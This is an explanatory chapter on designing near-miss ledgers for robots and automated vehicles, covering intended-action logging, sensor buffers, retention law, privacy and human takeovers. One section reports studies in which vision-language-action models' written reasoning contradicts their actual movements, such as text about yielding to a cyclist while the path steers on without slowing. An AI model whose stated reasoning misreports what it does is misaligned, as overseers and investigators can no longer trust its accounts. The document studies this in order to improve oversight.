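Everything so far assumes that the software contains a plan to save. Some newer robots instead run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The software may then have no route, list of detected objects or stored choice between alternatives.

The network's output still records the intended action over a short period. Many of these models produce a sequence of movements at once. DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, generates ten steps at a time, each with three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The ledger should keep the whole sequence, including the steps the robot never reached. If a model of this kind drove the warehouse robot and issued ten commands of 1.5 m/s, each lasting 0.1 s, the sequence would carry the robot 1.5 m. The worker was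 1.2 m away, so the unexecuted steps would show that the robot was on course to hit the worker.

The software has to save the movement sequence when the model generates it, because running the model again may produce a different one. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled ten sequences from the same model for the same image and written plan, simulated each, and executed one whose outcome matched the plan. Their method works because the samples differ. In one of their examples, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the movements picked up cream cheese instead.

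Replay requires the model file, the random seed (the number that determines the random choices), and the model's exact inputs, including the images after cropping and resizing, the instruction, and any memory of earlier steps. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robotic laboratories, stores the seeds, file fingerprints, and both the committed and the measured targets, so that an audit can rebuild each run from the saved data. Replay can still fail, because Jiang and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same episode don't always agree, and a company that rents its model over the internet may not be able to get the old version back. A saved sequence can still be read in either case.

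When replay works, it allows a test that no log can provide. An engineer can erase the worker from the saved images, run the model again with the same seed, and compare the movements. If they barely change, the model was probably not responding to the worker. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used this method on driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, and checked by hand that the edited images contained no leftover shadow or glare from the missing object.

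### Can a written explanation stand in for a plan?

Some VLAs also generate text before they move, such as a sentence about slowing down for a pedestrian. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* trains models on text derived from a rule-based planner's working, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model rewarded during training for movements that match its text. Evidence from 2026 suggests that such text is still a poor record of intention, even though it is easy to read and looks like the missing plan.

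In the most direct test, Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model's text said it would go left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. Alpamayo 1.5, a later model from the same NVIDIA family, matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), about what chance would give. Another driving model, AutoVLA, matched in 187 of 202 (93%). The test is crude because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. But AutoVLA also matched in 66 of 74 scenes (89%) drawn from the same collection as Alpamayo's, so bends probably don't explain the whole gap between the models.

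A match doesn't prove that the text guided the movement, since both could come independently from the same images. To test this, Manalu and colleagues rewrote the models' text and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. Reversing the decision stated in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting AutoVLA's text or replacing it with filler affected its path more than changing what the text said. AutoVLA's text matched its path more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did, but its path depended less on the content of the text.

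A robot arm's stated intentions can be an even less reliable guide to its actions. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, checked whether DeepThinkVLA's gripper movements matched the intentions stated in its text. After a stated intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1% it didn't move detectably. Many of those cases may not be mismatches, because the arm could have been on its way to an object it intended to grasp, or already holding it. The movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. Replacing the text with gibberish made no significant difference to how often the robot completed its task.

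The same study also contains the best evidence that a model's text can influence its driving. Karnik and colleagues used a second model to guide Alpamayo 1.5 toward more accurate text. On 300 difficult simulated drives, statements about braking more than doubled, the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled, and the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. So this model's text about braking has some influence on its speed, although its text about left and right barely predicts its path. An engineer can't assume that a model that passes one of these tests will pass the other.

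Near misses are also a hard case for such text, because they often involve something unusual. For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text and path were both appropriate and agreed with each other in 4.6% of cases, and the best model's figure was 7.6%. In one scene Alpamayo's text described yielding to a cyclist, but the path it produced involved steering without slowing down. The percentages are rough because the images were artificial and another AI model did the scoring. Foutter and colleagues also show that checking for consistency isn't enough, because a model can produce text that fits the scene and the movement perfectly but compute the movement in some other way.

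Published guidance differs on whether to log this text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans. *Agent Flight Recorder* records the proposed action but deliberately leaves out the reasoning behind it. For a near-miss ledger, the text is worth keeping because it takes little storage and may point to what the model failed to detect. It should have its own field, labelled as generated text, and nobody should use it to fill in the intended action. If the warehouse robot's text had mentioned slowing for a worker while the saved sequence held ten commands of 1.5 m/s, the intended action would still be to drive on at 1.5 m/s. The reviewer should record the mismatch as a separate fault.

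## What context should be saved, and for how long?

The saved command shows that the warehouse robot was about to drive on at 1.5 m/s, but not why the planner missed the worker or whether the same stop would have worked on a wet floor. To find that out, an investigator needs the context, meaning the state of the robot, the people, the building and the software at the time. Much of it is gone within hours, because the worker walks off, a cleaner mops the floor, and the robot downloads a new map overnight.

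### What an investigator needs

| Context | Reason to save it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Shows what was there, including things the software ignored |
| Objects the software detected | Separates a recognition fault from a sensing fault |
| Positions and movements of people | Gives the gap, and whether it was closing from both sides |
| Task and load | A heavier robot may take longer to stop |
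| Lighting and floor | Darkness affects cameras; water and dust affect braking |
| Operating limits in force | Shows what the safeguards allowed at that moment |
| Software and map versions | Lets an engineer repeat the event and find other machines with the same fault |
| Recent maintenance, battery level | Points to worn brakes, a moved sensor or low power |
| Warning lights and sounds | Shows whether the person could have noticed the robot |
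| Differences between clocks | Shows how far to trust the order of events |

The first two rows are most useful together. If the worker is visible in the camera image but missing from the list of detected objects, the recognition software failed. If a stack of pallets hid the worker from the camera, better recognition software would not have helped, and the remedy may be to move the pallets.

The load can make the difference between a near miss and a collision. Suppose a heavy pallet had cut the robot's braking from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s². The robot would have needed 1.24 m to stop, 0.30 m during the delay and 0.94 m while braking. The worker was 1.2 m away, so the robot would have hit them at about 0.3 m/s.

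The safety limits in force at the time can also change the diagnosis. Many safety scanners stop a robot when something enters a zone of a set length. If the zone was 1.2 m long, the worker may have been in plain view for several seconds before the robot got that close, and a longer zone would have stopped the robot farther away. If the zone was 3 m long, something must have hidden the worker until the last moment, and lengthening the zone further wouldn't help.

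Few robots carry a light meter or a floor sensor, but other data can stand in for them. A camera's exposure settings indicate how dark the aisle was. If the wheels' speed doesn't match the robot's movement, the wheels are slipping.

Battery level can help investigators as well as the maintenance team. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ASENA*, describe a humanoid robot with a safeguard that rejects movement commands when the battery is low or the position estimate is out of date. Without a record of those two readings, such a refusal would look like an unexplained stop. Their system saves each run as a single file that aligns sensor readings and robot states with actions, feedback and program code, so an investigator doesn't have to match up separate logs.

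The table includes warning lights because people can also fail to notice a machine. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, lists people's lack of awareness of robots as a hazard.

Clock errors can make all of this unreliable. If the scanner's clock and the wheels' clock differ by 0.1 s, the robot's calculated position is off by 0.15 m, which is the whole gap. The entry should include the last measured difference between the clocks as well as the times themselves.

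### The rolling buffer

Nobody knows in advance which seconds of data will matter, and storing all of them is expensive. The usual solution is a rolling buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data continually overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, a program copies the buffer to permanent storage and adds the next few seconds of data.

Suppose the warehouse robot produces 20 MB of data a second, and the site keeps 30 s from before each trigger and 10 s from after it:

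(30 + 10) s × 20 MB/s = 800 MB per event

Saving 50 events a day across the site would take 40 GB. One robot recording everything around the clock would fill about 1.7 TB a day, 43 times as much.

The robot can travel 45 m in 30 s, so the clip will often include its entry into the aisle. The 10 s afterwards show whether it set off again while the worker was still there.

Cameras produce nearly all of the data. An uncompressed 640 × 480 colour camera running at 20 frames a second produces about 18 MB/s. A laser scanner that measures 1,000 distances 40 times a second, at 4 bytes each, produces 0.16 MB/s. A site could keep a full day of that scanner's data in 14 GB, about the size of 17 event clips.

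If a second trigger fires during the 10 s after the first, the program should extend the clip, because a repeated stop for the same person is more interesting than a single stop. An emergency stop that cuts power to the whole robot can erase the rolling buffer, so the recorder needs its own power supply.

People report events late. If a worker takes a minute to find the report button, a 30 s buffer will already have overwritten the event. Ten minutes of data at 20 MB/s takes up 12 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive, so a longer buffer for human reports is practical.

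### Slow hazards need longer windows

A 30 s clip suits a robot in an aisle but not a hazard that builds up gradually. If a laboratory heater drifts upward by 0.5 °C a minute and a cut-off acts when it is 30 °C too hot, the hazard takes an hour to develop. The clip would show a rise of only 0.25 °C, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise.

The saved window should begin before the first sign of trouble, so its length depends on how the problem develops, not on what triggered the recording. Dust may collect on a lens for a week, brakes wear over months, and a map is wrong from the day someone moves a rack.

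Long windows take little storage for such quantities because they need few readings. One temperature a second, stored in 8 bytes, takes about 0.7 MB a day, or 250 MB a year. The warehouse robot could likewise save its deceleration at every stop. In the example, a decline from 1.5 to 1.3 m/s² would have reduced the 0.15 m gap to less than 4 cm. A chart of ordinary stops would show that decline even if nobody had been standing in the aisle. A photograph of the same wall marker each morning would similarly reveal a dirty lens.

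### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for the device, which is intended for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

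Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and another indexes the stored data. The rest hold operational data in a rolling store, with fields for:

- the robot's own time, battery level and Wi-Fi status
- the position demanded of each motor and the position it reached
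- touch, infrared, line-following and temperature sensors, gyroscopes and accelerometers
- camera stills and microphone clips
- text commands to the robot and its replies
- the robot's decision about its next action, with an optional reason
- anything else the manufacturer wants to add

The paired motor fields are a good choice because they record the intended and executed actions side by side, at least at the lowest level. The draft also has separate fields for the robot's clock and the recorder's, in case they disagree. Times can easily go wrong. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command stamped 08:40:27 comes after a record stamped 08:40:38, presumably because of a typing error.

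The draft is too loose to serve as a specification for near misses. Every sensor, motor and decision field is optional, so a recorder that saves none of them could comply. The draft also has no dedicated field for the map, the operating limits or the people nearby, although a manufacturer could add these.

The suggested timing is a bigger problem for fast machines. By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 s, and camera images every 10 s or less often. The warehouse stop took 1.2 s, so it could fall between two readings, one with the robot at full speed and the next with it standing still. The robot could travel 15 m between two camera images, so there might be no picture of the worker. Those rates may suit a slow companion robot, but the warehouse robot needs many readings a second.

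The store also has no trigger to protect an event's records from being overwritten. At the default rates, the recorder writes 36 records a minute, so a store of 10,000 records would fill in less than five hours and then begin to replace old data. Someone would have to extract the event's data during the same shift.

A list of fields is only a guess about what investigators will need, and the team designed an experiment to test it. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to stage an accident in a studio fitted out as an assisted-living flat. An actor would play an 85-year-old woman whose robot may have injured her and failed to call for help. A recruit with no background in robotics and no advance knowledge of the accident would play the neighbour who finds her, and a health professional would play the paramedic. The recruit and the health professional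 would then write statements, and the researchers would photograph the scene. A team of outside specialists would have one day to work out what had happened from the statements and the recorder's data, while the researchers filmed them.

The design is sensible because the investigators weren't there and can't fill gaps from memory. A warehouse could do something similar inexpensively by staging the aisle stop with a mannequin, then giving the file to an engineer from another site and asking them to explain what happened. Any detail the engineer has to guess is a field missing from the file.

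While planning the experiment, Winkle and colleagues also asked whether sensors elsewhere in the home count as part of an assisted-living robot that relies on them. The same question applies to warehouse robots. Data from the software that assigned the route, the door sensors and the ceiling cameras may all help explain a near miss, but a recorder on the robot won't capture that data unless someone connects it to those systems.

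The team has built and tested recorders for two small research robots, the e-puck and MIRO. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield invited comments on the draft and called it incomplete because it covers only the data and its format. According to the University of Oxford, the project later presented the standard to robotics experts and policymakers at a roundtable with a British parliamentary group. None of the legal duties below requires the standard's format.

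### What the law requires

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless deployment | Sensor data from at least 30 s before a collision | Three years after the collision | Already in force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Log of interventions and safety-software versions | Five years after the software upload | 20 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
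| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

In California, companies that apply to deploy self-driving cars beyond testing must certify that a recorder stores sensor data from "at least 30 seconds before a collision with another vehicle, person, or object", according to the California DMV's adopted text. The recorder must keep the data "in a read only format" until someone downloads it. The underlying statute, reproduced by the legal reference site LegalFix, requires this recorder to be separate from any other the law requires.

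California's rule requires a car to save sensor data from the 30 s before a crash, but not before a near miss. A car that can do this must already hold recent data, so saving near misses too would mainly require more triggers and more storage. The rule also doesn't require saving the car's intended action.

The EU Machinery Regulation probably requires a log when a technician changes the scanner's settings, but not when the scanner stops the robot. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires control systems to enable "the tracing log of the data generated in relation to an intervention". This could be read as a duty to log every safety stop, but elsewhere in the same annex "intervention" refers to someone's legitimate or illegitimate access to the machine's hardware or software.

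The log must also cover versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market. The machine must be able to identify its safety software "at all times in an easily accessible form", which would make it easy to fill in the version field in a near-miss entry.

The one-year duty is closer to a near-miss ledger because it covers "data on the safety related decision-making process" in software-based safety systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. But it applies only to autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", so it would not cover a robot that runs on fixed rules.

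Both retention duties exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. That wording may not forbid other uses of the data, but a cautious site would collect its ledger data separately, for a safety purpose it has stated to its workers.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the regulation applies from January 20, 2027. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives wanted to postpone the logging and software-protection requirements to December 11, 2027. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 didn't include that delay.

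The same amendment changed how the EU AI Act applies to robots. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and to monitor it in use. Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

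According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logging duty begins on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to machinery, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including those of Article 19, into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 as the deadline for those requirements to apply. Their value to investigators will depend on which events the Commission requires machines to log.

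UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The system logs events such as switching the automation on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. These records can help show whether the driver or the car was in control, but the system doesn't store the camera or radar data needed to find out what the car missed.

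### Recording people at work

A camera clip can show whether the worker was looking at the robot or had stepped over a barrier, but it can also show who was sitting down during the night shift. If managers use clips to discipline people, workers will have a good reason not to press the report button, and the ledger will lose events that only people notice.

Legal protection for the people recorded varies. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines "personal information" as data about a vehicle's end user or passengers, excluding whatever the vehicle needs to operate safely, so the definition does not cover a pedestrian in the camera's view. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects anyone whom the data can identify, and limits how much data an organisation may keep and for how long. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless data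 protection law provides otherwise.

The rolling buffer protects privacy because the robots overwrite everything except the saved clips. Fifty 40 s clips a day add up to 33 minutes of recording for the whole site. That protection disappears if supervisors can watch the cameras live. The ten-minute buffer for human reports should therefore stay encrypted on the robot, and nobody should be able to open it unless someone reports an event.

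Blurring faces only partly protects workers' identities, because in a quiet aisle at night, the time on the clip and the shift rota are enough to identify the worker. Blurring also hides where the worker was looking. Replacing the person with a stick figure can preserve posture and head direction while hiding more of their appearance.

Blurring software has to find a person before it can blur them, so it may also miss a worker whom the robot's recognition software missed, perhaps because of poor light or an unusual posture. Someone needs to check the clips before sharing them. Engineers also need the original images to replay the event through the robot's model.

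The site should therefore keep both the blurred and the original footage for a while. Most staff would see only the blurred version. Opening the original could require approval from both a safety engineer and a representative chosen by the workers, and the system could automatically record who viewed it and why. A written rule should bar managers from using clips to measure productivity or punish ordinary mistakes. The site shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court may be able to order it to hand over the footage.

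The rules for recording sound should be stricter than those for images. A conversation with a home robot may explain what the robot did, so the ethical black box has a field for microphone clips. In a warehouse, a microphone would mostly record workers talking to each other, so it should stay off unless the robot takes spoken commands.

Keeping scanner data for a long time and camera images only briefly is a better compromise than recording scanner data alone. Recording only scanner data would avoid most of these problems, since a person appears in it as little more than a pair of legs, but without cameras a site could no longer identify many of its false stops.

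### A retention schedule

The periods below are a starting point for the warehouse, subject to any longer legal minimum.

| Data | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Rolling buffer | 10 minutes, on the robot |
| Clips of events that were only counted | 45 days |
| Original clips for full entries | Until staff have checked the corrective change |
| Blurred clips, scanner data and context for full entries | Five years |
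| Slow readings such as braking and temperature | The life of the machine |

Keeping every clip for 45 days leaves time for the monthly review of a random sample of minor events. If 5 of the 50 daily events become full entries, storage comes to about 1.8 TB for the 45 days of clips and 7.3 TB for five years of clips from full entries, or 9.1 TB in total. Keeping every clip for five years would take 73 TB. After an injury, a legal claim or a request from an authority, the site must be able to suspend deletion of the related data.

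Once the site deletes the original images, engineers can no longer use them to test whether newer software would have recognised the worker. For the most instructive events, the site can restage the scene with a mannequin, in the same aisle and the same light, and keep that footage indefinitely.

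## What should be recorded about the intervention?

The entry has to describe the intervention from the first detection until the warehouse robot went back to work, so that an engineer can tell how close the stop came to failing and which part of it to fix. The intended action and the context show only that the robot was driving toward a worker.

| Field | Warehouse entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
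| What acted, and how | Laser scanner, through the brakes | A site can maintain or copy a barrier only if it knows which one worked |
| What it detected | An object in the path, 1.2 m away | Helps to separate real danger from a false stop or an internal fault |
| Time of detection | 0 s | Late detection and slow braking need different repairs |
| Time of the stop signal | Not logged | Splits the delay between the scanner and the brakes |
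| Time the machine responded | 0.2 s | Shows whether the brakes still meet their specification |
| Smallest margin | 0.15 m | Shows how much could have gone wrong before contact |
| Barriers that failed to act | The planner's object recognition | Often points to the real fault |
| Harm done by the stop | None | A stop can injure people or spill a load |
| How operation resumed | Automatic restart once the worker had left | The same danger may still be there |

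The missing stop-signal time matters because the robot had so little margin for extra delay. If the delay grew, an engineer who had only the detection and braking times couldn't tell whether the scanner or the brakes had slowed down.

The record should mark each barrier as worked, failed, not yet needed or absent. The planner failed because it should have slowed the robot long before the scanner had to. If the robot sounded a warning and the worker didn't react, the warning failed too. A contact bumper that the worker never touched was not yet needed. The assessment of severity will depend on which barriers had not yet been needed.

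The entry should also name the type of stop. *Physical AI* explains the three stop categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 keeps the power on after a controlled stop. A category 0 stop can make an arm drop what it is holding.

### The danger can grow after the intervention begins

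| Time | Event | Gap | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Scanner detects the worker | 1.20 m | 0.80 s |
| 0.2 s | Braking begins | 0.90 m | 0.60 s |
| 0.75 s | Time to collision reaches its lowest value | 0.30 m | 0.45 s |
| 1.2 s | Robot stands still | 0.15 m | None, because the gap has stopped closing |

Time to collision kept falling for more than half a second after the brakes came on. A program that saved this value only at the start of braking would record 0.60 s and make the event look milder than it was. The entry should include the lowest value over the whole stop.

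On roads, danger can also continue after a person intervenes. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers by hand, leaving out those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The drivers had not necessarily reacted badly, since brakes need time to work. But about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved five seconds after the handover, so a clip that ends at the takeover would miss much of the danger.

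Wang and Zhou also found that when drivers took over by braking or steering, the action began before the system registered the switch in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 s, but the warehouse robot covers 12 cm in that time, which is most of its final margin. An entry should record both times. It should also say how the person took over, because a driver who cancels the system with a button leaves no trace in the pedal or steering data.

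It is harder to record when a person noticed a hazard. The data shows when a driver braked, but not when the driver first saw the cyclist, and any time the driver gives afterwards is an estimate. Software also shouldn't infer what the driver noticed from the machine's list of objects. In 97 of the 323 cases that Wang and Zhou labelled as rapid closing, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. In some of those cases, the driver may have been reacting to a vehicle that the list left out.

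### Designed stops, improvised stops and luck

Each entry needs a code for what prevented the harm, because the same number of near misses can reflect different levels of protection. Suppose a robot nearly hits someone ten times in a month. If the scanner stopped the robot every time, the planner needs work, but the site has some evidence that the scanner works as a last defence. If workers stopped the robot by shoving empty pallets into its path, safety depends on who is on shift. If all ten people stepped aside by chance, there was no defence.

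The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's pharmacy reporting form has a field that is a useful model, *What prevented the event from reaching the patient?* The reporter can answer that a safeguard worked, that the person who made the error caught it, or that someone else did, or can choose "unknown" or "other". The field has no code for luck, which a robot ledger should add so that lucky escapes don't end up under "other".

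A designed stop is one that the site planned and can test again, and it can be made by a person. For example, a test driver whose job is to brake for cyclists the car fails to detect provides a designed stop, while a passing colleague who unplugs the robot is improvising. The reviewer should ask whether the site had given someone the task of stopping the machine, along with the training and means to do it. An improvised stop is a good reason to build a designed one in the same place, and a lucky escape is a more urgent reason.

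The Oregon form treats its answers as mutually exclusive, which would be a mistake here. The warehouse stop was designed, but it also depended on the worker standing still. If the worker had moved 15 cm toward the robot during the 1.2 s stop, the gap would have closed. The entry should list the scanner as the main reason and the worker standing still as a contributing piece of luck.

Contact without injury needs the same care. AHRQ PSNet, the US health research agency's patient safety site, counts an error as a near miss even when it reaches the patient, if the patient is robust enough to escape harm. If a robot rolls against a worker's steel toecap, the toecap is a designed barrier only if the site requires safety boots; otherwise the worker escaped injury by luck.

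### Dividing a takeover into segments

*Physical AI* divides the record into an autonomous segment, an intervention segment and a resumed segment so that a takeover doesn't hide the robot's failures. In its example, a robot arm reaches for a mug and misses, an operator steers the arm to the right place, and the robot resumes control and finishes the job. The survey counts the episode as assisted, even though the last segment is autonomous and successful.

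The survey also recommends saving what triggered the takeover and how it ended. During the intervention, the robot executes the operator's commands, but its software may keep proposing movements of its own. If the software spends ten seconds proposing the same movement that missed, returning control to it would probably repeat the failure.

The ledger also needs a field for the purpose of the operator's action. An operator might pull the arm away from someone's hand to protect that person, or move it to the mug to complete the task. Software that learned from both actions without a label might treat the withdrawal as a way to pick up mugs.

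The entry should cover what happened after the restart in as much detail as the stop. *Physical AI* distinguishes removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and continuing the task. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. For instance, the warehouse worker may have left the aisle while the robot still has a plan based on a scene without people. The entry should state who or what allowed the restart, what they checked first, and whether the robot made a new plan or continued with the old one. If the robot stops again for the same person, the reviewer should link the two entries.

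### What OopsieRecover learns from a takeover

*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a robot can gain from a detailed record of a few takeovers. A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm while a person watches. When the person takes over, the system saves a fixed number of steps from just before the takeover (the pre-intervention window), because these should contain whatever prompted it. The system also saves the person's movements and, if the robot resumes control, its first steps afterwards.

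The person then describes the cause in their own words and assigns a correction type, which groups takeovers with the same purpose. One type was avoiding a collision with a coffee machine's steam handle. The movements needed change whenever the machine or the mug moves, but the purpose stays the same.

A second AI model turns each group into a short program. One part specifies when the correction applies, and another scores how badly the robot is doing, for example by how close the mug is to the handle. The system checks the program against the record. The score must be worse before the takeover than during the person's correction, and the program must raise an alarm at least once in the pre-intervention window. On later runs, when the alarm goes off, the robot generates several possible movements and carries out the one with the best predicted score, without any change to the original model.

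Bahety and colleagues used three to six corrections per task on three tasks with a real arm. The robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, against 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, retraining the model directly on the person's movements helped in the scene where the person had made the correction, but not when the objects had moved. On a simulated coffee mug task, OopsieRecover reached 84% success after eight corrections and the retrained model reached 28%, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the retrained model had the same number of corrections or three times as many.

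In another test, the researchers steered the arm toward the steam handle in ten new scenes. A program made from a single correction raised the alarm and prevented the collision in all ten. That is impressive for one example, but with only ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

These experiments are good evidence for saving a written reason and the seconds before a takeover along with the movements. They don't show how much the written reason contributes by itself, because the competing methods also differ in other ways. The programs describe only positions and distances, so they would not capture a correction such as "grip it more gently".

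OopsieRecover sets its alarm at the lowest danger score in the pre-intervention window, on the assumption that this level of danger prompted the person to take over. If the person had stopped the arm because of a strange noise instead, the program would learn to avoid the wrong thing.

### Asking people why they acted

The person who stopped the machine may be the only source for why they stopped it, and a leading question can distort their account. "Did you stop it because it was too close to the worker?" suggests an answer, and most people will agree with it. A leading question can also change what someone remembers, so asking a better one later may not recover the original reason.

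The first account should come within minutes, once the machine is safe and the person isn't supervising anything else. A voice note of 20 seconds is enough. A longer conversation should follow before the end of the shift, with someone who doesn't manage the person. If several people saw the event, the interviewer should talk to them separately and before they compare accounts. A suitable order is:

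1. "Tell me what happened, starting just before you stepped in."
2. "What did you notice first?"
3. "What did you expect the robot to do next?"
4. "What did you do, and did you consider anything else?"
5. "Is there anything I haven't asked about?"

The third question is especially useful because an operator may have stopped a robot that was about to stop anyway. Reviewers can compare what the operator expected with the robot's saved plan. If they differ, the robot may need to signal its next action more clearly.

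The interviewer should write down the person's own words before offering a list of correction types, since people tend to fit their story to the options. The interviewer should show any video last, because it can help someone remember the order of events but also shows things they may not have seen at the time. The interviewer should record anything the person adds after watching in a separate note and leave the original account unchanged.

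"I don't know" is an acceptable answer to the question of why someone intervened. People sometimes hit a stop button before they can say what alarmed them, and they may invent a reason if an interviewer insists on one.

### Remote operators

"Remote operator" can mean someone doing remote assistance or remote driving, and the entry must record which job the person was doing. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines remote assistance as information or advice given to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it can't manage. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how an operator may suggest points for the vehicle to pass through while the vehicle still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) attributes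 driving to the automated system in remote assistance and to the person in remote driving.

Advice can cause a near miss as well as prevent one. If a remote assistant tells a stationary warehouse robot that the aisle is clear and the robot sets off toward a worker, the ledger should record the advice with the intended action, and whatever then stops the robot as the intervention. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that vehicles need guidance they can interpret without ambiguity, so the entry should contain the exact message, how the software interpreted it, and whether the machine followed it.

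A remote operator also sees the scene late. With a video delay of 0.25 s, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s is about 0.38 m further on than it appears. The entry should include the images shown on the operator's screen and the times when the video arrived, the operator acted and the machine received the command.

These times also show whether the operator could have helped. The warehouse robot needs 0.75 m to brake and had 1.2 m, which left 0.45 m, or 0.3 s at full speed. A remote operator would have had that long to receive the image, recognise the worker, press the button and get the signal back to the robot, which is not realistic. The site therefore had no human barrier for this hazard, and the entry shouldn't list the operator as one that failed.

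In remote driving, a person may take the action that nearly causes harm. Hans (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 183 cases in which a safety driver inside the car overruled a remote driver in training. The 25 trainees drove more than 14,000 km, and interventions became significantly less frequent within their first 400 km. An entry should therefore include the operator's experience with that type of machine. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers the same number of events and includes only those in which the remote driver had not reacted or had reacted inappropriately, so 183 is not the total number of times a safety driver took over.

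### When the stop itself does harm

In 2026 the news site TechCrunch examined injury reports that companies had sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The reports covered test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports more than 20 injuries, including sprains, back pain and whiplash, and says many were caused by hard braking or quick changes of direction.

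According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026), Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after a car braked for unexplained reasons. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that wasn't there. Some stops followed what the drivers called a "nogo" event, in which an internal problem shuts down the whole automated system. For such a stop, the field for what was detected should name the internal fault, because there may have been nothing on the road.

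Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles driven in testing. The companies are right that an injury count means little without the miles driven, but mileage doesn't show how many of the hard stops were necessary. Working that out would require the number of hard stops and the share that were false. The injury count is probably also too low, since Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that OSHA's narrow reporting rules leave the data incomplete.

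People outside the machine can get hurt too. US regulators began investigating Zoox in 2024 after two reports that motorcycles had hit its cars from behind when the cars braked suddenly, according to The Washington Times (2024).

If a stop injures someone, the event is an accident, and the site should write an accident report and link it to the ledger entry. The entry still needs the intervention fields, because the remedy depends on whether the stop was warranted. If a driver gets whiplash because the car braked for a real cyclist, the braking prevented a larger harm. If the car braked for nothing, it injured the driver without preventing any harm.

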